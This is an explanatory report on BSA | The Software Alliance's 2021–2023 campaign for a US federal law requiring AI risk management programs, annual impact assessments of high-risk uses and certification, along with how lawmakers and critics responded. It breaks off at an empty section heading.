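# BSA | The Software Alliance's 2023 campaign for a federal law requiring AI impact assessments

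## How BSA came to ask for an AI law, 2021 to summer 2023

BSA | The Software Alliance is a Washington trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses. In 2023 it asked the US Congress to regulate how its own members and their customers build and use artificial intelligence. That September, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, asked a Senate subcommittee for a law that would require companies to run risk management programs, carry out annual impact assessments of high-risk uses of AI, and certify publicly that they had done both (Espinel 2023, *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*).

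Industry lobbies more often ask Congress to hold off on regulating. Politico's *‘It’s got everyone’s attention’*, by Brendan Bordelon and Mohar Chatterjee, called it "somewhat unusual" in May 2023 for technology companies to want new rules. Other business groups did not join in. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce told Politico that Congress should first list the gaps in existing regulation and avoid prescriptive rules for now.

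### A lobby for business software

By September 2023 BSA had 39 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce, Cisco, Adobe and Workday. Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple were not members, and OpenAI joined only in July 2024 (BSA, 2024). Besides lobbying, the association runs what it describes as compliance programs to promote legal software use. It now calls itself the Business Software Alliance.

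These companies sell employers, banks and hospitals products that consumers rarely see: cloud storage, customer databases, human resources software, and tools that control who can log in to which systems. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants takes on a legal risk if the software discriminates, and it may hesitate to buy without reassurance. Chandler Morse, Workday's vice president for corporate affairs, told Politico that "reasonable safeguards" on AI were "a way to build trust". A legal duty on every vendor would reassure buyers across the whole market.

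A vendor also has limited control over what its customers do with a product, and may never see their data. BSA has therefore pressed for separate duties for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them, which limits what a vendor must answer for. It has resisted rules modeled on consumer products for a similar reason. BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, filed with a Commerce Department agency in June 2023, gives the example of a company that retrains a language model to recognize corporate forms or transcribe internal meetings. BSA considered that much less risky than some consumer-facing uses of such models.

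BSA also faced the prospect of rules written by other governments. Craig Albright, its vice president for US government relations, told Politico that China, the European Union and the American states were all moving ahead while the federal government was "conspicuously absent". For companies that sell the same product in all of those places, a federal law was a chance to influence the other governments' rules.

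### A tool from privacy law

BSA uses "impact assessment" to mean a documented review inside a company. Staff identify the risks of an AI system, estimate how much harm it could do, and record what they did to reduce that harm. Environmental law had used impact assessments for decades, but the version BSA had in mind came from data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires an organization to write a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

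By 2023, Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia had privacy laws in effect that required assessments for particular activities, such as processing sensitive personal data, selling personal data or targeting advertisements. Espinel counted seven more states whose laws would soon require them too.

BSA argued that many companies operating across state lines already had procedures for privacy assessments and could adapt them to AI. This would take more work than the argument suggests. In a privacy assessment, a company examines what happens to people's data. To assess an AI system for discrimination, it must also decide what fair treatment would look like and check whether the system's outputs differ between groups.

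### *Confronting Bias*

After a year of work with member companies, BSA published *Confronting Bias*, a framework for assessing AI systems, on June 8, 2021. BSA used "bias" to mean that a system systematically and unjustifiably gives worse results to members of particular demographic groups. The framework contains more than 50 "diagnostic statements", each describing an action for a company to take, arranged in order of the three stages of a system's life. BSA also matched kinds of bias to the stages at which they arise.

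| Stage | Kind of bias | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Problem formulation | The goal rests on a faulty assumption, or the team picks a poor stand-in for what it wants to predict |
| Design | Historical | The training data records past discrimination |
| Design | Sampling | The training data contains too many or too few people from some groups |
| Design | Labeling | The people who label the data make subjective judgments |
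| Development | Proxy | An input variable closely tracks race or another trait that the team has left out |
| Development | Aggregation | One model serves groups that differ in relevant ways, and works well only for the dominant one |
| Deployment | Deployment | The system meets people or conditions unlike those in its training data |
| Deployment | Misuse | Someone uses the system for a purpose its builders did not intend |

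BSA illustrated problem formulation with a case that researchers had uncovered in 2019. Many hospitals used an algorithm to pick out patients who needed urgent care. Nobody can measure a person's future medical need directly, so the system used the cost of care as a stand-in because it was easy to obtain. Black patients have historically had less access to health care, so a Black patient's past bills are likely to be smaller than those of a white patient with the same illnesses. Smaller bills produce a lower risk score, and the hospital gives priority to the white patient. This can happen even if the model predicts costs very accurately, so a test of that accuracy would miss the fault, which lies in the choice of cost as the target.

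Under BSA's method, the design team records at the start what problem the system should solve, what exactly the model predicts, and which groups of people it could affect. For the hospital algorithm, that record would have shown that the model predicted cost, where a reader would expect need. It is harder to know whether a reviewer inside the company would have objected. Researchers found the fault when hospitals were already using the system.

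BSA wanted full assessments only for some systems, such as a tool that affects who gets credit or housing. A tool that predicts which fonts a document uses might not need one. Companies were also to consider the setting, the kind of data and the degree of human oversight. BSA paired the assessment with a governance structure of written policies, a compliance team separate from the product team, and senior managers accountable for the decision to release a high-risk system. This structure was the forerunner of the risk management programs BSA asked for in 2023. Responsibility depended on the customer's part in training the model. The vendor would carry most of it when it supplied the same fixed model to everyone, and the customer would carry most of it when its own data went into a custom-built model.

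The framework also left each company to choose the fairness measure that suited its system and record its reasons. BSA accepted that no one can remove all bias from an AI system. It cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, which no system can satisfy all at once. Reducing bias against one group can also increase it against another, or make the system less accurate overall. A law on this model would require companies to follow a procedure but would not set how fair the result had to be.

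BSA dates its call for legislation to 2021, and documents from that year support this. On the day it released the framework, BSA (2021) called on governments to require companies to assess high-risk uses of AI, and Espinel promised to "help lead this effort". On October 13, Aaron Cooper, BSA's vice president for global policy, made the request to an AI task force of the House Financial Services Committee. In written testimony, filed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2021), he recommended that Congress require an impact assessment before any organization deploys a high-risk system, and offered the BSA framework as "one useful roadmap".

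This request asked for less than BSA did in 2023. Cooper's recommendations did not include annual repeat assessments, public certification or a list of the decisions that would count as high-risk. They came more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the alarm in Congress over chatbots in 2023 cannot explain why BSA began asking for impact assessments. The EU's draft AI law, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, may have affected the timing. Espinel referred to the European work in the June release, although BSA must have started on its framework well before the draft appeared.

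### A federal framework to point to

In 2021 BSA could offer Congress only an industry template. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency that writes technical standards, was preparing a public one. Congress had told NIST in 2020 to develop an AI risk management framework, and the agency published a first draft on March 17, 2022, the National Law Review reported. In its comments on the draft, BSA strongly agreed that companies should manage risk throughout a system's life, and pointed NIST to *Confronting Bias*. It also sent a chart matching passages of its own framework to entries in NIST's. The chart shows where BSA saw overlap, but does not establish that NIST took anything from BSA.

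NIST released the final version on January 26, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *New AI Framework Offers Guide on Bias, IP, Data Privacy Risks* (2023). It is voluntary, and it divides a company's work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies for AI risk and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out where the system will operate, whom it will affect and what could go wrong.
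- **Measure:** evaluate the system for fairness, privacy, explainability and other marks of trustworthiness.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most and act on them.

Espinel saw a precedent in NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework. It also began as voluntary guidance and remains voluntary for companies, but federal agencies have had to use it since 2017. BSA could now suggest that companies meet a legal duty to manage AI risk by following a document the government had written.

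### The attempt to revive the ADPPA

On July 20, 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The ADPPA was a consumer privacy bill, but its section 207, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 117-669*, dealt with algorithms.

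The section first banned using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability in access to goods or services. It then required two kinds of review. "Large data holders", companies above certain thresholds, had to assess any algorithm that used personal data and posed "a consequential risk of harm", first within two years of enactment and then every year. They had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, data and outputs, and judge whether it was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. They also had to explain how they would reduce potential harms, including unequal effects by race or sex and restricted access to housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance or credit.

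The second review applied to developers. A company that knowingly developed an algorithm to process personal data for a "consequential decision" had to evaluate the algorithm's design and training data before putting it on the market. Companies had to send both kinds of document to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, within 30 days of finishing them, and to Congress on request. Publishing a summary was optional. Under section 301, an executive of each large data holder also had to certify to the FTC every year that the company had internal controls for complying with the act.

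The ADPPA thus included the annual cycle and the certification a year before BSA proposed them to the Senate. Neither was in Cooper's 2021 recommendations. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that BSA borrowed them from the bill. BSA was also not the only source of the underlying idea. Politico noted that its proposal resembled the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 Democratic bill that would have let the FTC require companies to evaluate their AI systems for bias and effectiveness.

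BSA and the bill differed on disclosure. BSA argued in its June 2023 comments that staff would examine a system less rigorously if they knew a regulator or the public would automatically see the result. It preferred that companies certify their own compliance and keep their assessments available to regulators who asked for them during an investigation.

In spring 2023 Albright told Fox News that BSA was working closely with the House committee on a new version of the bill. The interview centered on the term "consequential decision", which the bill did not define even though developers' duties depended on it. "It really is just a phrase in there currently," Albright told Politico. Without a definition, a vendor could not tell whether the law covered its product. BSA wanted the bill to define high-risk AI through such decisions, and Albright listed credit, housing, employment, health care and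 insurance. That definition would cover a system that recommends against a mortgage because of bad data, but not a chatbot with a political slant, which worried some people more at the time.

Albright called the plan "a very digestible bite", thought it "doable this year" and reported "good reactions" from lawmakers. Albright had reason for optimism, since the committee had already approved the language almost unanimously and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican co-sponsor of the ADPPA, now chaired it. A committee aide told Fox News that a federal privacy and security law was the most important step toward certainty and safety in AI. Brookings noted that the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Jon Ossoff all called for privacy legislation at a Senate hearing in May with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios (2023) reported that month that the ADPPA would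 probably return soon and could provide a basic structure for national AI rules.

But the committee had not yet reintroduced the bill, and a spokesman for McMorris Rodgers would not tell Politico whether a new version would contain AI provisions. The larger obstacle was in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, had refused to take up the ADPPA in 2022 and had criticized its "major enforcement holes". Politico found little sign that she had changed her mind. California's attorney general and nine others objected that the bill would override stronger state privacy laws. A better definition of "consequential decision" would not have settled these disputes, which were about privacy law.

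## What BSA asked Congress to require, June to December 2023

Between June and December 2023, BSA described the law it wanted in four documents. In June it filed comments with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to hold companies accountable for AI. Espinel testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee on September 12 and to one of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on October 18. Kate Goodloe, a BSA managing director, testified to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee on December 6 (*Testimony of Kate Goodloe*, 2023).

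None of these is a draft bill, and they leave some points open and differ on a few. From September on, though, the three core requirements were always risk management programs, annual impact assessments and public certification. Goodloe repeated them almost word for word five weeks after President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI. She argued that the order did not replace legislation, because only Congress could set durable rules for private companies.

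### The three requirements

Espinel described a risk management program as a governance framework (policies, processes and people) and a repeatable procedure for impact assessments. She argued that a fixed list of product requirements soon goes out of date, whereas a program builds checks into each product's development. A company would have to decide who is responsible for an AI system, when the development team must consult the compliance team, and what to do when something goes wrong. It could use the NIST framework, which Espinel called "one way" to do this.

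Espinel was more concrete in her written answers after the Senate hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In her example, designated staff first review an AI system and refer it for closer review if it seems risky. An internal board may do the second review, and it can usually tell the engineers what to change. One senator had asked what happens when the engineers and the board disagree, but Espinel did not say.

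The program would have to cover risks "across AI systems", including those that needed no impact assessment. But a company with no high-risk AI would apparently not need a program, because BSA's June comments placed the duty only on companies that develop or deploy high-risk systems.

Under the June comments, a company would assess a high-risk system before launch, once a year after that, and whenever it materially changed the system's purpose or the type of data going in. Routine software updates would not require a new assessment. The annual assessments matter because even an unchanged system can get worse as real-world conditions become less like its training data, a problem engineers call drift.

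BSA also gave examples of what staff might do in an assessment. They could compare the demographic make-up of the training data with that of the population the system will serve, and add data on underrepresented groups. If an input is closely correlated with race, they could record why it is needed. BSA recommended that people who had not worked on the system review the test results. These were suggestions for good practice. The lists of what a company must document are much shorter and are discussed below.

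BSA said least about certification. In June it suggested only that companies "may want to" certify their assessments themselves, as an alternative to disclosing them. By September it was asking Congress to make certification compulsory. Espinel explained the other two requirements to the Senate at length but gave this one a single line. She did not say who would sign the certificate, how much detail it would contain or what the penalty would be for a false one. The ADPPA had specified which executive had to sign.

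### Which uses would count as high-risk

In June BSA described high-risk AI loosely, as systems likely to create high risks, and mentioned discrimination, privacy and safety among the possible harms. The September testimony has a closed list. AI would be high-risk if it determined a person's eligibility for:

- housing
- employment
- credit
- education
- access to physical places of public accommodation, such as shops and hotels
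- health care
- insurance

Every item on the list concerns a decision about an individual. The list leaves out self-driving cars, deepfakes of politicians and models that could help someone write malware, however dangerous they might be. It also leaves out policing and criminal sentencing. BSA said it kept the list narrow because most business AI does little harm and assessing it would cost money for no benefit. At the hearing, Espinel's examples of such low-risk AI were software that detects a missing email attachment and software that changes the background on a video call.

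Espinel's spoken answers went further than her written list. When a senator asked about transparency, she gave the example of a government deciding who gets public benefits as a high-risk use, and said the law should require assessments for both companies' decisions about consumers and governments' decisions about citizens. Later in the hearing she again included access to government services. Including them would have extended the requirement considerably, since an error in a benefits system can cut off a family's income. But a written answer she gave the committee afterward names only housing, education, employment, credit, health care and insurance, and in October she returned to the seven items on the September list.

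BSA's Goodloe also recommended that federal agencies use the NIST framework when they buy and run high-risk AI systems, and that the White House budget office define high-risk government AI by whether it makes consequential decisions about individuals. But she asked for the three requirements only for private companies. Espinel's remarks on public benefits therefore look more like improvised examples than a change in the proposal.

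### Why BSA wanted separate duties for developers and deployers

BSA argued for separate duties for AI developers and deployers because they know and can change different things. *AI Developers and Deployers*, a two-page BSA paper from March 2023, gives the example of a software company that builds a system to help a bank sort loan applications. The software company knows what data it used to train the system and how the features work, but it doesn't meet the applicants or decide who gets a loan. The bank does both, so it can judge whether its lending is fair and add safeguards. At the Senate hearing, Espinel added that the bank would know whether its loan decisions had disproportionately affected one part of the community.

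Each company would therefore write its own assessment. The table lists BSA's topics, with invented details to show how they might apply to a loan-scoring system.

| Topic | Software company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It built the system to score applications for personal loans | It will use the scores to decide which applications a loan officer reads first |
| High risks and steps to reduce them | Home address may stand in for race, so the company removed it | Staff may trust low scores too readily, so a second officer checks refusals |
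| Evaluation | Results of tests before sale | The bank's own tests, "if applicable" |
| Known limitations | Scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories | Not on the bank's list |
| Training data | An overview of the past loans it used | Not on the bank's list |
| Notice to the people affected | Not on the software company's list | A notice telling applicants about the system |
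| Monitoring after launch | Not on the software company's list | Checks on results and complaints, "if applicable" |

The two documents connect when the developer sells the system to the deployer. In its June comments, BSA wanted the developer to give the deployer the information reasonably necessary for an assessment, such as the system's capabilities, known limitations and guidelines for use. The bank in the example would learn about the system's weakness with short credit histories. If it lends mainly to young people or recent immigrants, it could send those applications straight to a loan officer or buy a different system. It would also learn that the scores were not designed for small business loans.

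After launch, the bank sees more of how the system performs than the software company does. If the bank starts refusing many more applicants from one neighborhood in the second year, the software company may not find out, because it does not see the decisions. BSA expected the bank to watch for such problems and have a way for people to report them, but did not say that the bank must tell the software company. Other banks that had bought the same system might go on using it with the same fault.

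A company could be both a developer and a deployer. BSA's example is a security firm that writes AI software to monitor network traffic and runs it on its own platforms. A bank that built and used its own loan model would also have both sets of duties.

The distinction is reasonable in the bank's case, and privacy law already makes a similar one, giving different duties to the company that decides how to use personal data and the company that processes it on the first company's behalf. But a developer's knowledge depends partly on choices the companies make. A software company often cannot see its customers' results because a contract or a technical barrier prevents it, and a different contract could let the bank share its refusal rates with the developer. BSA treated the limits on a vendor's knowledge as fixed, though a law could have required customers to give vendors some of that information.

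Neither list expressly requires a company to compare results by race or sex. Both companies must record the "known, likely, and specific high risks", but a company does not know about a risk it never looked for. A bank could fill in every item without checking whether it refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. BSA plainly did not intend this, since it recommended such checks elsewhere. In October Espinel also asked the House committee to make sure that a privacy law would permit them, but that would not require companies to carry them out.

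### A recruiter and a general-purpose chatbot

Chatbots are harder to fit into the scheme than the loan system, which had a single purpose that its maker knew. For example, a recruiter might paste 200 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, ask it to rank them, and interview the top ten.

The recruiter's employer is the deployer. Employment is on BSA's list, so the employer would have to complete an impact assessment before first using the chatbot and every year after, and include the chatbot in its risk management program and certification. The employer might object that the list refers to systems that "determine" eligibility, while the chatbot only ranked the applicants and a person made the decision. That defense would be weak for the 190 people nobody interviewed, and BSA's own example of a high-risk system only sorts loan applications. Still, a court would have to decide unless Congress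 wrote a clearer definition.

The chatbot's developer would probably have no obligations for this use. In October Espinel told the House committee that assessments should be required when a system is "specifically designed to make consequential decisions", or when a company uses it to make them. This most naturally means that the design test applies to developers and the use test to deployers. A general-purpose chatbot isn't designed specifically to choose job applicants. The sentence could also mean that either test triggers duties for both companies, but then a developer would have to evaluate uses it didn't know about, which BSA's argument was meant to prevent.

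The September testimony contains no such limit, although in it Espinel did refer to those who train AI systems "for high-risk uses". In October she also called the developer's document a "design evaluation" and used "impact assessment" only for the deployer's. The copy of the March paper on BSA's website uses the new name too, but the June comments and the September testimony use "impact assessment" for both developers and deployers.

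There may be a third company between the chatbot's developer and the recruiter. A software firm that turns a general-purpose model into a product for ranking résumés has designed a system for a consequential decision, so it would have to write a design evaluation. It would need information about the original model to do so, but BSA did not say whether the duty to share information covers a developer whose own system is not high-risk. For open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, BSA proposed that the original developer be responsible for testing, risk assessment and documentation up to release, and that rules on use apply to whoever deploys the model.

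So the recruiter's employer, which probably knows least about the model, would carry the whole duty. It could run some tests, such as submitting the same résumé under different names and comparing the ranks, but it could not inspect the training data or correct the model. The developer could run such a test once for thousands of employers and publish a warning if the results were bad. A developer can easily foresee that a chatbot will be used to rank job applicants, though BSA is right that it cannot foresee every use.

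BSA's timetable starts with an assessment before launch, but a recruiter who opens a chatbot in a browser does not launch anything, and the employer's managers may not know the recruiter is using it. In that case the risk management program would matter more than the assessment, because the company would first need rules on who may use which tools and a way to find out whether staff follow them.

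### What BSA wanted Congress to leave out

BSA's most detailed argument was against mandatory third-party audits, in which an outside firm would examine the AI system. In its June comments, BSA said that auditors had few agreed technical standards to measure a system against and that no professional body held them to ethical rules. A company could therefore pick an auditor whose methods suited it, BSA argued, and audits of similar systems might not be comparable. BSA added that an auditor might need trade secrets, consumers' personal data or access to the system itself, each of which would create privacy or security risks.

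BSA accepted that audits work in cybersecurity, where standards are well established and customers often insist on them, and it urged NIST and industry to keep developing standards for AI. It called impact assessments "currently the most useful" tool, which left room for audits later. To support this view, it quoted a report co-published by Workday, a BSA member, that praised impact assessments as familiar, practical and adaptable.

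The lack of standards was a problem in 2023, and it weakens internal assessments too, because a company that examines its own system can choose the most favorable method without anyone outside seeing the choice. BSA's answer was several layers of review inside the company, which helps only if the reviewers are free to disagree with the people who want to sell or use the product.

New York City had already taken the opposite approach with Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post the results on its website, including the rate at which the tool selects people from each group. BSA told the NTIA that other governments should not copy this law. It objected to the outside audit and to demographic categories that differ from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity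 Commission's. It also objected to publishing the results, arguing that low selection rates might discourage people from applying and leave the workforce less diverse. BSA offered no evidence that applicants behave this way. They might, but publication would also let them avoid an employer whose tool treats them badly, and give the employer a reason to fix it.

BSA also opposed publishing the assessments or sending them routinely to regulators, because it feared this would make them less candid. In October Espinel told the House committee that the FTC should be able to review assessments and design evaluations "as part of an appropriate investigation".

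An impact assessment would help the FTC once it suspected a company. The company would already have written down what it knew and what it did about it, so it could not easily claim later that nobody had thought of the risk. The assessment would be less help in identifying which companies to suspect. A certificate would show that an assessment existed, but not whether it was any good. The FTC would have to learn of the problem from a complaint, a journalist or an employee, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how an algorithm scored other people.

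It is also unclear how strong the penalties would be. Espinel wanted state attorneys general as well as the FTC to enforce a federal privacy law, and she supported fines for a first violation, but she did not repeat these points for AI. They might still have applied to AI if Congress had put the privacy and AI rules in one bill, as the ADPPA did.

Her last objection concerned the ADPPA's civil rights provision, which bans using personal data to discriminate. Espinel supported its aim but asked the committee not to apply it to service providers, companies that process data on behalf of a business customer. A firm that hosts an employer's recruitment software might otherwise be liable when the employer rejects applicants because of their race, even if the firm had no way of knowing what data the employer had used. But Espinel asked for a complete exemption, and her argument supports only a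 narrower one, for service providers that could not have known. A vendor that ran a biased scoring system for its customers might also count as a service provider, and the complete exemption would free it from the ban, though it might still have to do a design evaluation.

Finally, BSA asked in its June comments that any national AI law override state law, warning that states and cities might otherwise impose different obligations on the same system. Espinel's request to the House for "nationwide rules" was less explicit, and she did not say which state protections the federal law should replace.

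## How lawmakers and critics answered, September 2023 to early 2024

On September 12, 2023, Espinel told the Senate subcommittee, "Do not wait." No senator at the hearing argued against impact assessments, according to the Senate Commerce Committee transcript, but only Amy Klobuchar described a bill that resembled BSA's proposal. Ted Cruz, who did not attend, was the only senator to attack the proposal directly, and he did so in writing.

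### The senators' questions

Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she was working with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, on a bill that would require companies that develop and use AI to identify and reduce risks, with oversight by the Commerce Department. She asked whether developers and deployers are both responsible for reducing risk before a system goes on the market. Espinel agreed "100 percent" and added that their obligations should differ. This distinction mattered to BSA's members, who did not want to be held responsible for their customers' conduct. Klobuchar moved on to performers' rights in their voices and likenesses without pursuing the point.

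Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wanted Congress to ask first whether existing law dealt with a problem. Experts had persuaded him that it usually did, though not always. He asked Espinel to explain the difference between developers and deployers, and she repeated BSA's example of a bank that uses AI to help decide on loans.

Young also asked how Congress should treat transparency toward consumers versus transparency toward the government. Espinel replied that high-risk uses need impact assessments and low-risk ones do not, which did not answer his question.

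The subcommittee's chairman, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, then asked which transparency measures would do most to win consumers' trust. Espinel said that requiring impact assessments would increase transparency, because people need confidence that someone has vetted a system and keeps monitoring it. This transparency is narrow, because a rejected borrower would learn that the bank had checked its system but not what the bank had found.

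Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, suggested that the rules should depend on the sector or use. Espinel preferred to base them on use, so that a hospital would not have to assess its routine scheduling software just because it is a hospital. When Young asked another witness, Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University, for the clearest high-risk uses, Krishnan named autonomous vehicles first. BSA's list includes his other examples, health care, hiring and housing, but not autonomous vehicles.

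Much of the hearing was about deceptive AI-generated content, which BSA's proposal did not cover. Maria Cantwell described a family in her state who heard their daughter's voice on the phone, cloned by a scammer who wanted $10,000. Klobuchar had just introduced a bill on deceptive AI content in political advertisements, and all four of Brian Schatz's written questions to Espinel concerned AI-generated content or chatbots. BSA supported other measures for these problems, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and developing technical standards for showing whether an image is authentic.

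### Privacy first

Two Republicans at the Senate hearing raised the lack of a federal privacy law. Marsha Blackburn, who had worked on one for a decade, said such a law should be "a first step". Jerry Moran found it "annoying" to be discussing AI when Congress had not settled privacy.

This view was even stronger in the House. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Safeguarding Data and Innovation* (2023), Espinel testified to one of the committee's subcommittees on October 18 with four other witnesses, including former FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group. MeriTalk reported a bipartisan consensus that Congress had to pass a privacy law before comprehensive AI rules. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, reasoned that every AI application depends on collecting data with proper permission.

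All the witnesses and members of both parties at the hearing wanted to build on the ADPPA, which already contained impact assessments, the law firm Akin Gump noted in *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023). They also discussed the benefits of mandatory assessments and of giving the FTC more power to impose fines. The support for the ADPPA was encouraging for BSA, but it tied BSA's request to a bill that had already stalled once. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the House could accomplish much. In remarks published as *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation* (2023), he said the House had been without a Speaker for 16 days and faced a possible government shutdown in another 30.

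When Goodloe appeared before the House Oversight subcommittee on December 6, members asked about a different subject, the government's own use of AI. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024) records Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican chairing the hearing, asking whether President Biden's executive order would produce conflicting rules at different agencies. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked why NIST's framework should guide federal agencies and whether NIST could work well with the private sector. Goodloe answered that NIST's cybersecurity framework had become a "gold standard" worldwide. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said his general attitude to new technology was "laissez-faire". This focus was natural for a hearing on the executive order, but it did little to help BSA's request for a law covering private companies.

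### Ted Cruz and the 600-page assessment

Cruz, of Texas, was the senior Republican on the full Senate Commerce Committee. In his statement for the September hearing, he proposed that Congress pause before regulating AI, arguing that it understood the technology so poorly that it would "do more harm than good". He counted mandatory "NEPA-style" impact assessments among the most onerous ideas being proposed. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it.

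In written questions to Espinel, Cruz said that NEPA assessments had started out concise but now averaged more than 600 pages, with appendices averaging over 1,000 more. He said they took 4.5 years on average and sometimes more than 17. He asked how BSA would make AI assessments cheaper and faster than NEPA assessments, and he wanted "concrete evidence" of how they would affect large, medium and small businesses.

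BSA replied that a law could keep assessments short by limiting them to a core set of information. It listed five topics for a developer, from the system's intended use to a summary of how the company tested it before sale. It again cited state privacy laws, whose assessment requirements a company could often meet with a single process. It also said that a company can reduce an AI system's risk in different ways, such as changing the algorithm, using mathematical techniques that protect individuals' data, or reconsidering whether to deploy the system. BSA gave no cost figures for businesses of any size.

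The short list is a fair answer to the objection about length, and the comparison with NEPA was already weak. Cruz's page counts are for environmental impact statements, the most demanding kind of NEPA review. Agencies must publish drafts of these for comment, and opponents can sue over omissions, so agencies have good reason to include everything. The assessments BSA proposed would stay inside the company, and no official would have to approve them before launch. BSA could have made this argument to Cruz but did not. Making it would also have drawn attention to how little outsiders would see.

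Still, a list of topics does not limit a document's length. An "overview" of training data could take a paragraph or fifty pages, and a company's lawyers might prefer the longer version if they expected the FTC to read it eventually.

The lack of cost figures is a more serious problem. BSA's list covered only developers, but there are far more deployers. If a vendor sells a hiring tool to 5,000 employers, it writes one assessment a year and its customers write 5,000. The vendor could supply a template, which would save money but might produce 5,000 nearly identical documents with little information about how each employer uses the tool. The state privacy laws would not help a small business that operates in one state and has never done a privacy assessment. Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, suggested at the hearing that small businesses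 and companies that were only experimenting might face a lower standard. Espinel did not propose this in her testimony.

Espinel had told Hickenlooper that many BSA members already ran extensive risk management programs that included impact assessments. BSA could have asked those members what these cost, even though nobody knew the cost of a law that did not exist.

Cruz also asked which BSA members supported government-mandated assessments, and whether they supported annual ones. BSA answered that it supported annual assessments as an association and gave the web address of its membership list. This does not show that every member agreed, though there is no sign that any objected. Cruz had reason to ask, since he worried in a question to Strayer that large companies were dominating the debate and could bear the cost of regulation better than small ones. BSA's answer did not let him judge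 whether that was true of its members.

BSA gave better answers to the remaining questions. Cruz asked whether voluntary internal assessments had value. BSA said they did, because they prompt product teams to fix the problems uncovered, and because staff can consider information that would be hard to give outsiders without exposing trade secrets or personal data. It noted that the new privacy law in Texas, Cruz's state, also required internal assessments. But BSA wanted Congress to require them of every company with high-risk AI, to build confidence in the technology.

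Cruz then asked why Congress needed new rules when the Civil Rights Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act already applied to AI. BSA agreed that they applied and said an assessment could alert a company that its system might break them. Requiring assessments would add to existing law, because a ban on discriminatory hiring does not in itself make an employer test its software. Finally, Cruz asked whether BSA had held this view before ChatGPT. BSA had called for such a law since 2021.

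### Objections from those who wanted less regulation

ITI shared BSA's view that developers and deployers should have different responsibilities, but it did not want Congress to act yet. Strayer said in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (2023) that new legislation made sense only where existing law failed to cover a specific harm. He called the ADPPA's impact assessments and design evaluations premature and too broad, since they could have covered all algorithms, including many that are not AI. BSA's closed list of decisions partly addresses the complaint about breadth, but the two associations disagreed about whether such requirements were premature.

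Three think tanks sent the committee statements that favored lighter regulation. None mentioned BSA, and some of their arguments apply better to other proposals.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote that developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so many mandated audits or impact assessments "would be obsolete before they were completed". He also warned that a formal approval process would give opponents of AI several chances to block it. BSA's plan largely avoids these problems because companies would not have to wait for a regulator's approval and routine updates would not require a new assessment. But a yearly document could still fall well behind a system that changes weekly.

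Thierer's other arguments are harder to answer. He said audits of algorithms are less clear-cut than financial audits, where the numbers either add up or don't, and that no metric could establish the correct amount of privacy, safety or security. BSA had also complained about missing standards, but only when objecting to outside auditors. Thierer also thought policymakers should judge how a system performs and not regulate how it is built. BSA's proposal is almost entirely about process, so a company with a fair system could break the law by not completing the required paperwork.

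Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argued that no fixed formula can define fairness. She imagined two shopping sites with error-free recommendation systems, one that considers only what customers like and another that also considers what they can afford. The two may show poorer customers different products, and it is not obvious which system is fairer. BSA accepted much of this, since its own framework let each company choose and justify a fairness measure. Omaar wanted regulators to look at harm after it happened and base penalties on the company's intent, its negligence and the damage done.

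Omaar also objected to rules that apply to risky decisions only when AI is involved. She did not apply this objection to lending or hiring, which she considered outside the subcommittee's remit, but it could also apply to lending. Under BSA's plan, a bank whose loan officers made every decision themselves would not have to write an assessment, even if they discriminated more than the software would. That could discourage banks from adopting a better system. One reason to treat software differently is that a single faulty model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of decisions at many companies, but BSA's list does not depend on how many people a system affects.

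Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute was mainly concerned with mandatory labels. She argued that if the law required a notice on every product that used AI, people would see the same warning on spellcheckers and search engines and learn to ignore it. BSA had left these tools out of its proposal. But Huddleston also wanted regulation only for harms that were certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible, and otherwise preferred voluntary best practices. Few of the decisions on BSA's list would meet that test. For example, being denied a mortgage because of bad data is serious for a family, but they can usually apply to another bank.

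### Objections from those who wanted more

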